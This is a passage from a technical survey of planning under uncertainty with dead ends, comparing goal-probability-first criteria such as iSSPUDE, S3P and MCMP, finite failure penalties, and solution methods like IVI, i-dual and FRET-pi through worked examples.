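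The two aims are equivalent only if every climb ends either at the summit or in death, but climbers can also turn back. In this model, a climber who has gone home for good is in a dead end, just like one who has died, because neither can reach the goal anymore. Suppose a climber who follows an aggressive plan reaches the summit with probability 0.6 and dies with probability 0.1, while one who follows a cautious plan reaches it with probability 0.5 and dies with probability 0.01. Otherwise the climber turns back. The iSSPUDE criterion selects the aggressive plan, even though its probability of death is ten times as high.

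Someone who really valued their life infinitely would choose neither plan, since staying at home is safer than both. Counting a safe return as a goal would not fix the example, because staying at home would then succeed with probability 1 and the best plan would be never to set out. The workshop paper describes the aim as reaching the goal "alive". This rules out plans that reach the summit by sacrificing the climber, but it still doesn't distinguish climbers who turn back from climbers who die.

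So the infinite penalty applies to missing the goal for any reason. This suits the earlier example of shutting down a nuclear reactor much better, because failing to reach that goal is itself the disaster.

### Ranking policies by an ordered pair

Formally, iSSPUDE assigns each policy π a pair of numbers in each state s:

( Pπ(s), [Jπ | Pπ](s) ).

Pπ(s) is the goal probability of policy π in state s, and [Jπ | Pπ](s) is its conditional cost. One policy ranks above another in s if its goal probability is higher, or if their goal probabilities are equal and its conditional cost is lower.

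If neither policy can reach the goal from s, both have a conditional cost of 0, so they tie. A policy is optimal if no other policy outranks it in any state.

Because the pair is ordered, any two policies can be compared. Researchers working on planning with several objectives usually instead compute every policy that no other policy beats on all measures, and leave the choice to a person. Kolobov and colleagues considered this impractical because it takes too much computation.

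The definition also keeps the SSP condition that improper policies have infinite expected cost. As the workshop paper notes, this excludes zero-cost loops. S3P has no such condition. Teichteil-Königsbuch's example with four policies has a zero-cost dead end, so it is not an iSSPUDE.

Kolobov called S3P undecidable in his thesis because, without the condition, an agent with a memory can keep improving its result by repeating a profitable loop. That seems too strong, since the original definition of S3P compared only stationary deterministic policies. Kolobov restored an optimum by applying the same restriction, but he pointed out that finding it is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. The restricted problem includes the hard problem of finding the longest route through a network that visits no point twice.

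### Reducing the problem to an ordinary SSP

With the condition on costs in place, the problem is much easier. Once the planner knows the maximum goal probabilities P*, it can turn an iSSPUDE into an SSP without dead ends:

1. Remove every dead end, that is, every state where P*(s) = 0.
2. In each remaining state, keep only the actions that preserve P*, meaning those for which Σ T(s, a, s′) P*(s′) = P*(s).
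3. Replace each transition probability with

T′(s, a, s′) = T(s, a, s′) · P*(s′) / P*(s).

The costs, the goals and the starting state do not change. Step 2 ensures that the new probabilities for each action sum to 1.

In a small climbing problem, high camp lies between base camp and the summit, and the only failure is a fatal fall. The climber reaches the summit with probability 0.6 from high camp, and the best achievable probability from base camp is 0.8.

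| State and action | Cost | Original outcomes | Outcomes after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base camp: ridge | 2 | summit 0.5, high camp 0.5 | summit 0.625, high camp 0.375 |
| Base camp: glacier | 5 | summit 0.8, fall 0.2 | summit 1 |
| Base camp: wait | 1 | base camp 1 | base camp 1 |
| Base camp: face | 1 | summit 0.7, fall 0.3 | action removed |
| High camp: climb | 4 | summit 0.6, fall 0.4 | summit 1 |

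The ridge reaches the summit with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, the same as the glacier. Reweighting reduces the chance of passing through high camp from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.375, because some of the climbers who go that way never reach the summit. The Bellman equation for the new problem is

J(base) = min { 2 + 0.375 × 4, 5, 1 + J(base) } = 3.5,

so the best plan is to take the ridge.

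To see why this works in general, take any successful run from s₀ through s₁, s₂ and so on to the goal. The new probability of the run is its original probability multiplied by

[P*(s₁) / P*(s₀)] × [P*(s₂) / P*(s₁)] × … × [1 / P*(sₙ₋₁)].

Everything cancels except 1 / P*(s₀), so the new problem multiplies the probability of each successful run by this same factor. For example, the probability of the run through high camp rises from 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375.

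Suppose a policy reaches the goal with probability 1 in the new problem. Dividing out the factor shows that it reaches the goal with probability P*(s₀) in the original problem, so it is a MaxProb policy. Its expected cost in the new problem is the average cost of its successful runs, weighted by their original relative probabilities, which is its conditional cost. Minimizing ordinary expected cost in the new problem therefore solves the second stage of the original.

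The new problem also meets both conditions for an SSP:

- A proper policy exists. Some stationary policy achieves P* from every state of the original problem, and it uses only actions that survive step 2. The reweighting raises its goal probability from P*(s) to P*(s) / P*(s) = 1.
- Every improper policy has infinite expected cost. Such a policy has some chance of running forever, and the condition on costs makes endless runs infinitely expensive. Waiting at base camp is an example. It preserves P*, so step 2 keeps it, but a climber who always waits pays 1 per step forever.

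Every SSP, and therefore every iSSPUDE, has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, so using memory or randomness cannot improve on it. This is an advantage over minimizing conditional cost alone, which can require an agent to keep count of its past gambles.

### IVI and SHS

The reduction gives an algorithm, IVI (Infinite-penalty Value Iteration). It first computes P* by a form of value iteration that also eliminates traps, which are closed loops that can support false values. It then builds the reweighted problem, solves it by ordinary value iteration, and in each state chooses an action that attains the minimum.

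The second stage performs the same update as Teichteil-Königsbuch's GPCI. GPCI starts both of its calculations from 0 outside the goal, but IVI can start from any values. This works in the first stage because IVI eliminates traps, and in the second because an SSP has only one solution.

SHS (Staged Heuristic Search), which Kolobov's thesis renames IHS, replaces value iteration with heuristic search in both stages. FRET finds the goal probabilities, and an algorithm such as LRTDP then minimizes cost in the reweighted problem. SHS needs initial estimates that never understate the probability of reaching the goal and others that never overstate the remaining cost, which let it skip many states. Its policy covers only the states the agent might visit when following that policy from the start, so it still covers every state the agent needs.

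### How large a finite penalty has to be

A planner could also avoid the two stages by using a very large finite penalty. To see how large, compare two policies. Let c₁ and c₂ be their expected costs before any penalty, averaged over all runs, and let p₁ and p₂ be their goal probabilities. Policy 2 is safer but more expensive. Their total costs are

c₁ + (1 − p₁)D and c₂ + (1 − p₂)D.

The safer policy has the lower total when (p₂ − p₁)D is greater than c₂ − c₁, so the crossover is at

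D = (c₂ − c₁) / (p₂ − p₁).

In the 2012 paper's three-state problem, the two policies have costs of 1 and 3 and goal probabilities of 0.5 and 1. Dividing the difference in cost by the difference in goal probability gives (3 − 1) / (1 − 0.5) = 4, the penalty at which the two policies tie in the paper.

The same formula covers giving up, which has a cost of 0 before the penalty and a goal probability of 0. Giving up and the cheaper action have the same expected cost, including the penalty, at D = 1 / 0.5 = 2. The agent therefore gives up if D is below 2, takes the cheaper action if D is between 2 and 4, and takes the safe action if D is above 4. Its goal probability jumps from 0 to 0.5 to 1 as the penalty rises.

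There are finitely many stationary deterministic policies, and therefore finitely many crossovers, so a large enough D exceeds them all. Kolobov and colleagues state as a theorem that when D is above some finite threshold, the finite-penalty problem has exactly the same optimal policies as the infinite-penalty one. They only sketch the proof.

The full proof in Kolobov's thesis uses the threshold

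(Vmax − Vmin) / Δ.

Vmax and Vmin are upper and lower bounds on the expected cost of any such policy from any state, not counting the penalty. Δ is the smallest nonzero amount by which any policy's goal probability falls short of the maximum. Compared with a policy that falls short, a MaxProb policy lowers the expected penalty by at least ΔD and raises the other expected costs by at most Vmax − Vmin. When D is above the threshold, the reduction is larger than the increase, so every optimal policy for the finite penalty is a MaxProb policy.

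The thesis proves less than the 2012 theorem claims. It shows that a large penalty leads to the maximum goal probability, but not that it breaks ties as iSSPUDE does. A finite penalty can break ties differently because it ranks tied policies by their cost over all runs, while iSSPUDE counts only successful runs.

The threshold also doesn't help much in choosing D, because a planner generally can't find Δ without solving the problem. Kolobov and colleagues knew of no principled method, but they thought a good value was usually easy to guess by looking at the problem. How easy it is depends on the size of the gaps between the options. If the robot can choose between the road, which costs 3 and succeeds with probability 0.99, and a helicopter, which costs 500 and succeeds with probability 0.9901, it will prefer the helicopter only if D exceeds 497 / 0.0001, or 4.97 million, and few people would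 guess a penalty that large for a delivery problem with costs in the hundreds.

### The speed comparison

Kolobov and colleagues compared the two approaches on 21 competition problems, six from Exploding Blocksworld and 15 from a domain called Drive. Most had unavoidable dead ends. The team solved the finite-penalty version with LRTDP and the infinite-penalty version with SHS, using LRTDP in both stages of SHS to make the comparison fair. Both methods used a program called SixthSense to detect dead ends early.

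They set D to 500 after inspecting the problems. On all 21 problems, this produced a policy that was also optimal for an infinite penalty, and was at least ten times faster than SHS. It usually saved a similar amount of memory, but saved less on some problems where both methods visited nearly every reachable state.

The guess of 500 probably worked because the gaps in success probability were large. In the 2004 version of Exploding Blocksworld, for example, risking one more explosion than necessary lowers the chance of success from 0.49 to 0.343. With D = 500, the safer policy has the lower total unless it costs over 73 more than the riskier one. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about problems with small gaps. Confirming that 500 was enough also required the slower method.

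The slowness comes from FRET's search for P*, which has to start from estimates at least as high as the true probabilities. If every state can reach the goal with certainty, the only valid estimate is 1 everywhere. That estimate is already correct, but FRET still has to check its graph of the best-looking actions for traps, and with these equal values the graph contains every action in every state reachable from the start. SHS was therefore slowest relative to the finite-penalty method on problems where the agent could avoid failure completely. The same effect slowed it less on the other problems.

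A penalty of 500 could be considered too small to reveal how a larger one would slow the planner. If a dead end has an initial estimate of 0 and each step in it costs 1, a planner that hasn't recognized the dead end must update its estimate D times to reach the cap. However, raising D to 500 million in the finite-penalty runs changed solution times by a factor of 1.5 at most. The programs that supplied the initial estimates had identified most dead ends immediately and set their costs to D. Without those programs, with every estimate starting at 0, solution times rose by orders of magnitude. The speed of the finite-penalty method thus depends on recognizing dead ends early, and the experiments do not show that it would remain faster in domains where they are hard to recognize.

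Kolobov and colleagues saw one advantage in SHS, the slower method. It determines whether any policy is certain to reach the goal, whereas ordinary SSP algorithms assume that one exists, which is partly why they are fast. The researchers left open whether problems with an infinite penalty are fundamentally harder or whether a better algorithm had yet to be found.

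## Counting the cost of failed runs: MCMP in 2017

S3P leaves out the cost of failed runs, but a factory, for example, pays wages whether or not a job succeeds. *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux, 2017) proposed a criterion that includes this cost, called Min-Cost given Max-Prob (MCMP). Like S3P, MCMP considers only MaxProb policies, but it ranks them by their expected cost over all runs, including those that reach dead ends.

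One of the three, Teichteil-Königsbuch, had taken the opposite view five years earlier in the paper that introduced S3P, complaining that discounted planning "uselessly (and regrettably)" takes the cost of failed runs into account. However, discounted planning keeps adding a failed run's costs forever, whereas MCMP stops as soon as the run enters a dead end.

### A job for a robot or a human

A factory could give a job to a robot, which succeeds with probability 0.9 and costs $100, or to a human, who succeeds with probability 0.95 and costs $500. S3P and MCMP both rank the human first, because they compare costs only between policies with the same probability of reaching the goal. Under a criterion that adds a finite penalty for failure, the human would have the lower expected cost only if the penalty were more than $400 / 0.05 = $8,000.

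S3P and MCMP can disagree when options tie on probability of success. Suppose the factory could also hire a second person, who also succeeds with probability 0.95 but costs $480 if the job succeeds and wastes $2,000 in time and materials if it fails. The first person costs $500 either way.

Under S3P, you would compare $480 with $500 and hire the second person. Over 100 jobs, this saves $20 on each of the 95 successes but adds $1,500 to each of the five failures, so the total bill rises from $50,000 to $55,600. Under MCMP, you would compare the average bill per job, $556 for the second person and $500 for the first, and hire the first.

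### Where the count stops

Let T be the number of steps that a run takes to reach a goal or a dead end, whichever comes first. The MCMP value of a policy π is

M(π) = E[ C(s₀, a₀) + C(s₁, a₁) + … + C(s_T₋₁, a_T₋₁) ],

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t. A solution is a MaxProb policy with the lowest M. The sum includes the cost of the action that leads into the dead end, but nothing after that.

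This cut-off keeps the value finite. A MaxProb policy never reaches a state where it has no chance of success but another policy has some, because switching to the other policy there would raise its goal probability above the maximum. A stationary MaxProb policy therefore has some chance of success in every state it visits before a dead end, and its expected cost is finite for the same reason that conditional cost is finite in S3P.

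The cut-off alone would not be enough. A climber who waits at base camp forever never enters a dead end, so the count never stops and the expected cost is infinite. MCMP excludes this policy at the first stage because waiting forever has a goal probability of 0.

In Teichteil-Königsbuch's example with four policies, the S3P-optimal policy has an MCMP value of 1.1, whether staying in the dead end is free or costs 1 per step.

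Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, defines the cut-off slightly differently. Cost is no longer counted once the policy in use cannot succeed, even if another policy still could. The two definitions agree for MaxProb policies, for the reason just given.

Otsubo also builds the cut-off into the model. The agent can declare at any point that the run has failed, and its actions then have zero cost. If it later reaches the goal anyway, it incurs a cost of 1 per step forever, so it gains nothing by declaring failure while its policy might still succeed.

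Ending the count at the first dead end assumes that the agent can abandon a hopeless run immediately and at no further cost. This is reasonable for a worker who can put down the tools, but less so for a drone that no longer has enough battery to reach its destination. The drone is already in a dead end, but it is still flying and someone will have to recover it. A modeler can add such expenses to the cost of the action that leads into the dead end. Tied policies fail equally often, so the extra charge can affect the choice between them only if some failures cost more than others.

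In some problems, abandoning a run really has no cost. Grover, Zubia and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems*, measure how many times an adversary has to override an agent's decisions to make its policy miss a required level of success. The adversary might be a wind that pushes a drone off course. Each intervention costs 1, and the adversary can stop at any time at no cost.

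Grover and colleagues count interventions on all runs, as MCMP does, but their adversary only has to reach a given probability of success, not the maximum. In one of their examples, the agent aims to reach its goal with probability above 0.4. The adversary can prevent this with the fewest interventions on average, 1.1, by always intervening in one state and intervening a fifth of the time in another. Averaging over only the runs in which the agent fails would leave out the interventions the adversary made in the other runs.

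### Failing early and failing late

S3P and MCMP can choose opposite policies when one policy fails sooner than the other. Suppose a robot can travel from its depot to a clinic along a canal or over a hill. Each route has a gate that is locked half the time, and a robot that finds its gate locked cannot turn back. The canal gate is close to the depot, so reaching it costs 1 and the rest of the journey costs 9. The hill gate is at the clinic's entrance, and reaching it costs 8.

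| Route | Cost of a successful run | Cost of a failed run | S3P value | MCMP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canal | 10 | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Hill | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

S3P chooses the hill, where successful trips are cheaper. MCMP chooses the canal, where the robot finds out early whether the trip is hopeless.

In general, let p be a policy's goal probability, K its conditional cost, and F the average cost of its failed runs up to the dead end. Then

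M = pK + (1 − p)F.

All MaxProb policies have the same p, so S3P ranks them by K alone. MCMP also counts F, and weights F more heavily the more often the policies fail.

To see the effect of that weight, suppose an agent can choose between policies A and B, which both reach the goal with probability 1/3. Policy A starts with an action that costs 7/3 and leads to a dead end with probability 2/3. Otherwise, a second action, which costs 3, takes the agent to the goal. Policy B takes one action, which costs 4 and leads to the goal with probability 1/3 and to a dead end otherwise.

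A successful run costs 7/3 + 3 = 16/3 under policy A and 4 under policy B, so S3P chooses B. The MCMP value of B is 4, and that of A is

(1/3)(16/3) + (2/3)(7/3) = 16/9 + 14/9 = 10/3,

so MCMP chooses A. Over 900 runs, the costs add up as follows:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 300 successful runs | 300 × 16/3 = 1,600 | 300 × 4 = 1,200 |
| 600 failed runs | 600 × 7/3 = 1,400 | 600 × 4 = 2,400 |
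| All 900 runs | 3,000 | 3,600 |
| Average per run | 10/3 | 4 |

Policy A costs on average 4/3 more than B when it succeeds but 5/3 less when it fails. Failures are twice as common as successes, so A has the lower MCMP value. If the average costs of successful and failed runs stayed the same, A and B would have equal MCMP values at a success probability of p = 5/9, and above that MCMP would choose B, as S3P does.

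MCMP thus favors policies that fail early and at low cost. It cannot favor policies that fail more often, because the first stage has already fixed the goal probability. S3P ignores the cost of failures, so it would still choose the hill route if failing there cost 1 million instead of 8.

### Money spent or time to arrive

The case for MCMP is clearest when cost means money, fuel or anything else that the agent uses up even when it fails. Those 900 runs cost a total of 3,000 under policy A and 3,600 under policy B, and each policy succeeds 300 times.

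MCMP also gives the right ranking if someone can start again after each failure. It takes 1/p attempts on average to succeed once, so the expected cost per success is M/p. This is 10 for policy A and 12 for policy B. For the robot, it is 11 by the canal and 16 over the hill. Tied policies have the same p, so the one with the lowest MCMP value always has the lowest expected cost per success.

MCMP also has a practical advantage. Otsubo studies versions of both criteria that allow a small probability of failure instead of requiring the minimum. For S3P, each state must then include the cost accumulated so far, which makes the number of states infinite, whereas for MCMP it only needs an added label for whether the agent has declared failure.

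The strongest argument for S3P comes from problems where cost measures how long a successful run takes. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2026), in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, give the example of drones sent to fight a wildfire. If a drone crashes after ten seconds, those seconds do nothing to put out the fire. Roche et al. argue that the operator cares only about how often drones fail and how fast the successful ones arrive.

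The same reasoning applies to the clinic if the costs are minutes and there is only one robot. Patients whose delivery arrives wait 10 minutes if the robot goes by the canal and 8 if it goes over the hill. Patients whose delivery never arrives gain nothing if the robot gets stuck after one minute instead of eight. The hill route, which S3P chooses, is therefore better for the patients the robot reaches and no worse for the rest.

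This argument assumes that a failed robot can't be replaced. If the depot detects each failure immediately and can send another robot, the average time until a delivery arrives is 11 minutes by the canal and 16 over the hill. Failing early now helps because the next robot can leave sooner. A fire service with spare drones is in a similar position, so MCMP may give the better ranking even when cost means time.

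Roche and colleagues also warn that counting failed runs can create a "failure-seeking bias". In their example, a safe policy always reaches the goal at a cost of 20. A risky policy reaches it with probability 0.4 at a cost of 25, and otherwise fails after a cost of 5. With a penalty of 10 for failure, the risky policy's expected cost is

0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × (5 + 10) = 19.

A planner that minimizes expected cost therefore chooses the risky policy, even though that policy succeeds less often and costs more when it succeeds. This happens with any penalty below about 11.7.

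This is a good objection to small finite penalties, but it has much less force against MCMP, which rejects the risky policy at the first stage. A weaker version of the effect remains, because low-cost failures reduce policy A's average cost even though its successes cost more. But A fails exactly as often as B, so the reduction doesn't come from additional failures. Whether to count the savings depends on whether anyone benefits from them. The factory benefits if the costs are wages, but perhaps nobody does if they are minutes on a single delivery.

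### A large penalty agrees with MCMP

Kolobov's thesis proved that a large enough finite penalty leads to the maximum goal probability, but not that such a penalty breaks ties as iSSPUDE does. Policies A and B show that it does not always do so.

Suppose the agent pays a penalty D when it enters a dead end, and the run ends there. Every failed run then costs D more than before, while successful runs cost the same. For policy A, the expected cost is

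(1/3)(16/3) + (2/3)(7/3 + D)

= 16/9 + 14/9 + 2D/3

= 10/3 + 2D/3.

For policy B, it is

(1/3)(4) + (2/3)(4 + D)

= 4/3 + 8/3 + 2D/3

= 4 + 2D/3.

The penalty adds 2D/3 to both, so it cancels when they are compared:

(4 + 2D/3) − (10/3 + 2D/3) = 2/3.

Policy A is cheaper by 2/3 whether D is 50 or 50 billion. The finite-penalty model also lets the agent give up at the start for a cost of D. This is cheaper than policy A only if D < 10/3 + 2D/3, which means D < 10. (This is the same 10 as the expected cost per success, because reaching the goal is worth attempting only if failure would cost at least as much as a success does on average.)

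MCMP also chooses A, but S3P and iSSPUDE, which use the same conditional cost, choose B. Strictly, an iSSPUDE requires endless runs to have infinite cost, so let each step in a dead end cost 1. This changes none of the values above, because S3P excludes failed runs, MCMP stops counting at the dead end, and an agent facing a finite penalty gives up there rather than incur more cost.

This contradicts half of the 2012 theorem by Kolobov and colleagues, which equated a large enough finite penalty with an infinite one. They added that the optimal policies for such a penalty would also have the optimal conditional cost. But policy B is optimal for the infinite penalty and not for any finite penalty D. Policy A does better than B at every D, even though A's conditional cost is 16/3 and B's is 4.

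Their proof sketch correctly explains why policies with a lower goal probability eventually become too expensive, but it does not cover policies that tie. The error had no visible effect on their 21 test problems because at least one policy in each satisfied both ways of breaking ties. Disagreements between the two may therefore be uncommon in standard tests.

Roche and colleagues group S3P with a solver that uses very high penalties because both put safety strictly first. But the high-penalty solver, unlike S3P, breaks ties by the cost of all runs, including failed ones.

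A penalty would rank policies as S3P does only if every failed run had the same total cost, no matter how much the agent had spent before failing. If that total were D, policy A would cost 16/9 + 2D/3 and policy B would cost 12/9 + 2D/3, so B would be cheaper. When every action costs 1, discounting gives all failed runs the same total cost, so a discount factor close enough to 1 breaks ties as S3P does, while a large enough penalty breaks them as MCMP does.

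### When the criteria agree

If some policy is certain to reach the goal, S3P and MCMP agree with each other and with the ordinary SSP criterion. Every MaxProb policy then has p = 1, so no runs fail and the formula M = pK + (1 − p)F reduces to M = K.

If the maximum goal probability is below 1, S3P and MCMP still agree whenever F is the same for all the tied policies. This happens, for example, if the only risk is at the first step and that step always costs the same. The two criteria also agree if each policy costs the same whether it succeeds or fails, as with the robot and the human in the factory. Otherwise they may choose different policies, as they do with A and B.

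MCMP and the finite-penalty criterion have the same optimal policies once the penalty D is large enough, provided every action outside the goal has a positive cost. Above some finite D, only MaxProb policies can be optimal. These all have the same expected penalty, so their MCMP values determine which are optimal. The 2012 theorem was meant to establish this equivalence for iSSPUDE instead of MCMP.

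However, no single penalty works for every problem. For any penalty D, suppose one action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, while another costs D + 1 and always reaches it. The expected total costs are 1 + D/2 and D + 1, so a planner using that penalty chooses the first action, while one using MCMP chooses the second. MCMP removes the need to guess how large the penalty must be, but the planner has to find the maximum goal probability and the cheapest policy that achieves it.

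## Computing the two-stage rule, 2016 to 2026

Trevizan and colleagues find an MCMP policy by solving two linear programs, one for each stage of the rule. A linear program maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum of variables, subject to limits on other weighted sums of those variables, and standard software can solve very large ones. Here each variable is an occupation measure x(s, a), the expected number of times a policy takes action a in state s.

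### The rule as a flow problem

The variables behave like flows through a network. One unit of flow enters at the starting state, and each action divides its flow among the possible next states in proportion to their probabilities. The amount that arrives at the goal is the probability that the policy reaches the goal.

Take the robot that can travel to the clinic along the canal or over the hill. Let c and h be the flows that leave the depot by each route, and let o be the flow that continues past the canal gate when it is open. A robot at a locked gate can only wait, at a cost of 1 per step, so let w be the flow through that action. The first program is to maximize

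o + ½h

subject to

- c + h ≤ 1 at the depot,
- o ≤ ½c at the open canal gate,
- w ≤ ½c + ½h + w at a locked gate,

where no variable can be negative. Each constraint limits the flow out of a state to the flow into it. For any state s other than a goal, the general form is

Σ x(s, a) ≤ [1 if s is the starting state, otherwise 0] + Σ x(s′, a′) T(s′, a′, s),

where the first sum runs over the actions in s and the second over all the ways of getting there.

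The maximum in the example is ½, so pmax = 0.5, and the robot achieves it with either route or any mixture of the two. The second program keeps the same constraints, adds the requirement that o + ½h = ½, and minimizes the total cost

c + 9o + 8h + w.

Sending everything along the canal costs 1 + 9 × ½ = 5.5, and sending everything over the hill costs 8, so the solution uses the canal. The planner turns a solution into a policy by dividing the flow through each action by the total flow out of the state, which gives the probability of taking that action there.

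The second program counts the cost of actions for all the flow, whether or not it reaches the goal, so it minimizes the MCMP cost rather than the conditional cost used by S3P. A planner could still get an S3P policy by running the second program on the reweighted problem of 2012, which contains only the successful runs.

Linear programs take polynomial time to solve, so both versions of the two-stage rule take polynomial time in the number of states and actions. In that sense, they are no harder than an ordinary SSP, which partly answers the question that Kolobov and colleagues left open in 2012. But their question also covered problems with too many states for a planner to list, and those still require a good search method.

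### Why loops cannot inflate a flow

In the reactor example, the Bellman equations for goal probability had false solutions because two states could each take an inflated value from the other. Flows don't have this problem. One unit enters at "rods out" and moves to "rods in", where the shutdown action sends 0.6 of its flow to the goal. If the operator moves the rods up and down a thousand times on average before attempting the shutdown, the flow through the loop is about 1,000, but only one unit leaves the loop, so the flow into the goal is still 0.6.

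The first program may return a solution with pointless circulation, because circulation doesn't affect its objective. The second program removes it if every action outside the goal has a positive cost.

### Giving up for free

Because the constraints use ≤ instead of =, some flow can enter a state and never leave, which amounts to giving up at no cost. The usual linear program for an SSP requires equality, and that would make the example impossible to solve. The constraint for a locked gate would become w = ½c + ½h + w, which holds only if the robot never sets out. This is the same contradiction as J(ditch) = 1 + J(ditch), written in terms of flow.

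Because giving up is free, the minimum-cost solution without the requirement on goal flow would be to give up at the depot, for a total cost of 0. Fixing the flow into the goal at pmax ensures that the planner gives up only at dead ends. Suppose a solution delivered pmax while abandoning an amount ε of flow in a state s from which the goal was still reachable. Sending that flow on by the safest policy would deliver a further ε · P*(s), for a total above pmax. This is impossible because pmax is the maximum flow into the goal, as computed by the first program.

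For example, if the robot takes the canal and abandons 0.1 of the flow at the open gate, it saves 0.9 in cost but delivers only 0.4 of the flow. It can't make up the shortfall, because all the flow has already left the depot. At a locked gate, abandoning the flow loses nothing and avoids the cost of waiting. The option to abandon flow for free therefore stops cost from accumulating after the first dead end, as MCMP requires, without dead ends having to be identified in advance.

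This argument depends on the exact value of pmax, which software usually rounds. The second program has no solution if the rounded value is slightly too high, and if it is slightly too low, the planner can abandon a few runs that might have succeeded. This is usually harmless, but if one branch occurs once in 10,000 runs and costs 1 million to complete, an error of 0.0001 in pmax would allow the planner to abandon that branch and lower the expected cost by 100.

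Fixing the goal flow at its maximum also means that the planner doesn't need to randomize. A linear program that has an optimal solution has one at a corner of the region its constraints allow, and with flow constraints alone, each corner is a policy that takes one action in each state. Requiring the maximum goal probability adds no corners because it only selects one face of that region, whereas requiring an intermediate probability can add corners where the policy mixes two actions. Grover and colleagues solve a similar problem with an intermediate value, finding in polynomial time the fewest interventions that break a given policy. Their adversary only has to reach a threshold, so its best strategy in one state was to intervene a fifth of the time.

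### Searching over flows with i-dual

Writing out either program in full requires listing every state the agent could reach. The 2017 planner avoids this with i-dual, a heuristic search algorithm that works on flows. Every linear program has a counterpart called its dual, and i-dual gets its name because the flow program is the dual of the one whose variables are the values in the Bellman equation.

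i-dual starts with only the initial state and builds up the problem in rounds:

1. Treat every state at the edge of the explored region as a temporary goal, with an optimistic estimate of what lies beyond it.
2. Solve the linear program for the explored region.
3. Explore the temporary goals that receive some flow, by adding their actions and the states these lead to.
4. Repeat until no flow reaches a temporary goal.

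At that point the solution uses only explored states. The estimates for unexplored states were optimistic, so no policy that goes through them can do better.

The second program uses lower bounds on the remaining cost as estimates, and planning researchers have developed good ones. The first program needs upper bounds on the probability of success, for which the options are much poorer. According to Steinmetz and colleagues, the best available option in 2016 was to assign 0 to recognizable dead ends and 1 to all other states. With so little information, a search may have to explore a large region before ruling out a risky route.

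### Removing traps with FRET and FRET-π

Search algorithms that work on values instead of flows have the same poor estimates and must also deal with false loops, or traps, which FRET removes between searches. As Steinmetz and colleagues describe it, FRET merges the states of each trap into a single state, keeping the actions that can lead into or out of the trap and dropping those that only move around inside it. This does not change the maximum goal probability, since the agent can get from any state in the trap to any other with certainty. Each round removes at least one trap, and there are finitely many, so FRET terminates.

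The original FRET looks for traps among all the actions tied for best under the current estimates. When nearly every estimate is 1, almost every action is tied, and searching them all slowed SHS in 2012.

Steinmetz and colleagues proposed a variant, FRET-π, which examines only the actions that the current policy takes. In a building with a thousand rooms, all with an estimate of 1, the original FRET would check every corridor for loops, while FRET-π would check only those on the robot's current route. FRET-π may need more rounds because it finds fewer traps in each, but many of the traps it ignores never matter, since the best policy might not go near them.

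They tested both on 1,089 problems from planning competitions, planning with limited resources, and simulated attacks on computer networks. On the problems with loops, FRET-π increased the number solved by 32%. They had objected that the 2011 test of FRET did not separate the benefit of heuristic search from that of recognizing dead ends, so they also measured the two separately. Heuristic search with an estimate of 1 everywhere solved 9% more problems than methods without it, and adding dead-end detection raised the gain to 12%, so most of the improvement came from the search itself.

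Many problems don't need FRET because they have no loops. If every action uses up part of a budget, the agent can never return to an earlier state. The simulated network attacks have no loops because the attacker has no reason to try the same exploit twice, and Triangle Tireworld has none because all its roads are one-way.

### How ties and loops affect speed

In experiments, Trevizan and colleagues found that i-dual was up to about ten times faster than the best existing methods. Its speed-up on a particular problem probably depends on how many policies tie for the maximum goal probability and whether the problem has loops.

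In Triangle Tireworld, the agent drives from one corner of a triangular road network to another. Schmalz and Trevizan (2024) give the rules in *Efficient Constraint Generation for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*. Each move causes a flat tire with probability 0.5, the car can carry only one spare, and spares are available only at certain locations. A driver who has a flat and no spare is stuck. The probability of making five moves in a row without a flat is 1/32, so the direct route is very risky. The safe route is longer and passes through the third corner, with spares available along the way.

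Only this route reaches the goal with certainty, so MaxProb leaves no ties for the second program to break. The only difficulty is finding the safe route, and the number of states grows exponentially with the size of the triangle. There are no loops, so FRET's extra step takes little computation and avoiding it doesn't help i-dual. I-dual should therefore have little advantage over a FRET-based planner on this domain.

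i-dual should do better on problems where many policies tie. Its first program can stop as soon as it finds a policy that achieves the maximum, and its second can use cost estimates to choose among the tied policies. A planner that compares only probabilities cannot rank actions that tie, so it may explore many of them before it settles on a policy.

Exploding Blocks World falls between these two extremes. Plans that make the same risky moves in a different order can tie on their chance of success. But each unnecessary risk lowers that chance, so the first stage still rules out many plans.

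A user may not know beforehand how many ties or loops a new problem has. For Triangle Tireworld, it may be more useful instead to merge states that behave identically before starting the search. Steinmetz and colleagues built a planner that does this, and it did exceptionally well on that domain, including a version with a limited budget in which success was not certain.

i-dual was still in use in 2026 as the standard of comparison for strict priority. Roche, Chanel and Watanabe (2026), in *Planning with Formal Reachability Guarantees in Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead-Ends*, ran it on Exploding Blocksworld and an aircraft routing domain. Its policies had a significantly higher expected cost than those from their own method, which accepts any goal probability above a chosen minimum. This is not a defect in i-dual, since any algorithm that correctly applies the two-stage rule has to pay for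 the last bit of probability.

### When a budget comes first

Linear programs also make it easy to limit the expected use of a resource, such as tires. The planner can multiply the flow through each action by the amount of the resource that action uses, then add these up to get the expected total. It then adds a constraint to both programs requiring that total to be at most B.

Suppose half of all runs reach a point from which finishing takes 5 tires, and the other half reach a point from which it takes 25. Finishing every run would take 15 tires on average. If the average is limited to 10, the planner does best by finishing all of the first group, which uses 2.5, and using the other 7.5 to finish three-fifths of the second group. The overall success rate is then 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

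The planner therefore puts the budget first, then the probability of reaching the goal, and then the remaining cost. With a limit of 10, it chooses a policy that fails in a fifth of runs, even though another policy always succeeds, because that other policy would exceed the limit. The result is "safest first" only among policies within the budget.

The limit applies to the average across runs, so individual runs can exceed it. Steinmetz and colleagues studied a stricter budget, under which each run fails if it exceeds its own limit. An average limit of 10 tires would allow a policy that uses 20 in half of its runs and none in the rest, but a limit of 10 per run would rule it out.

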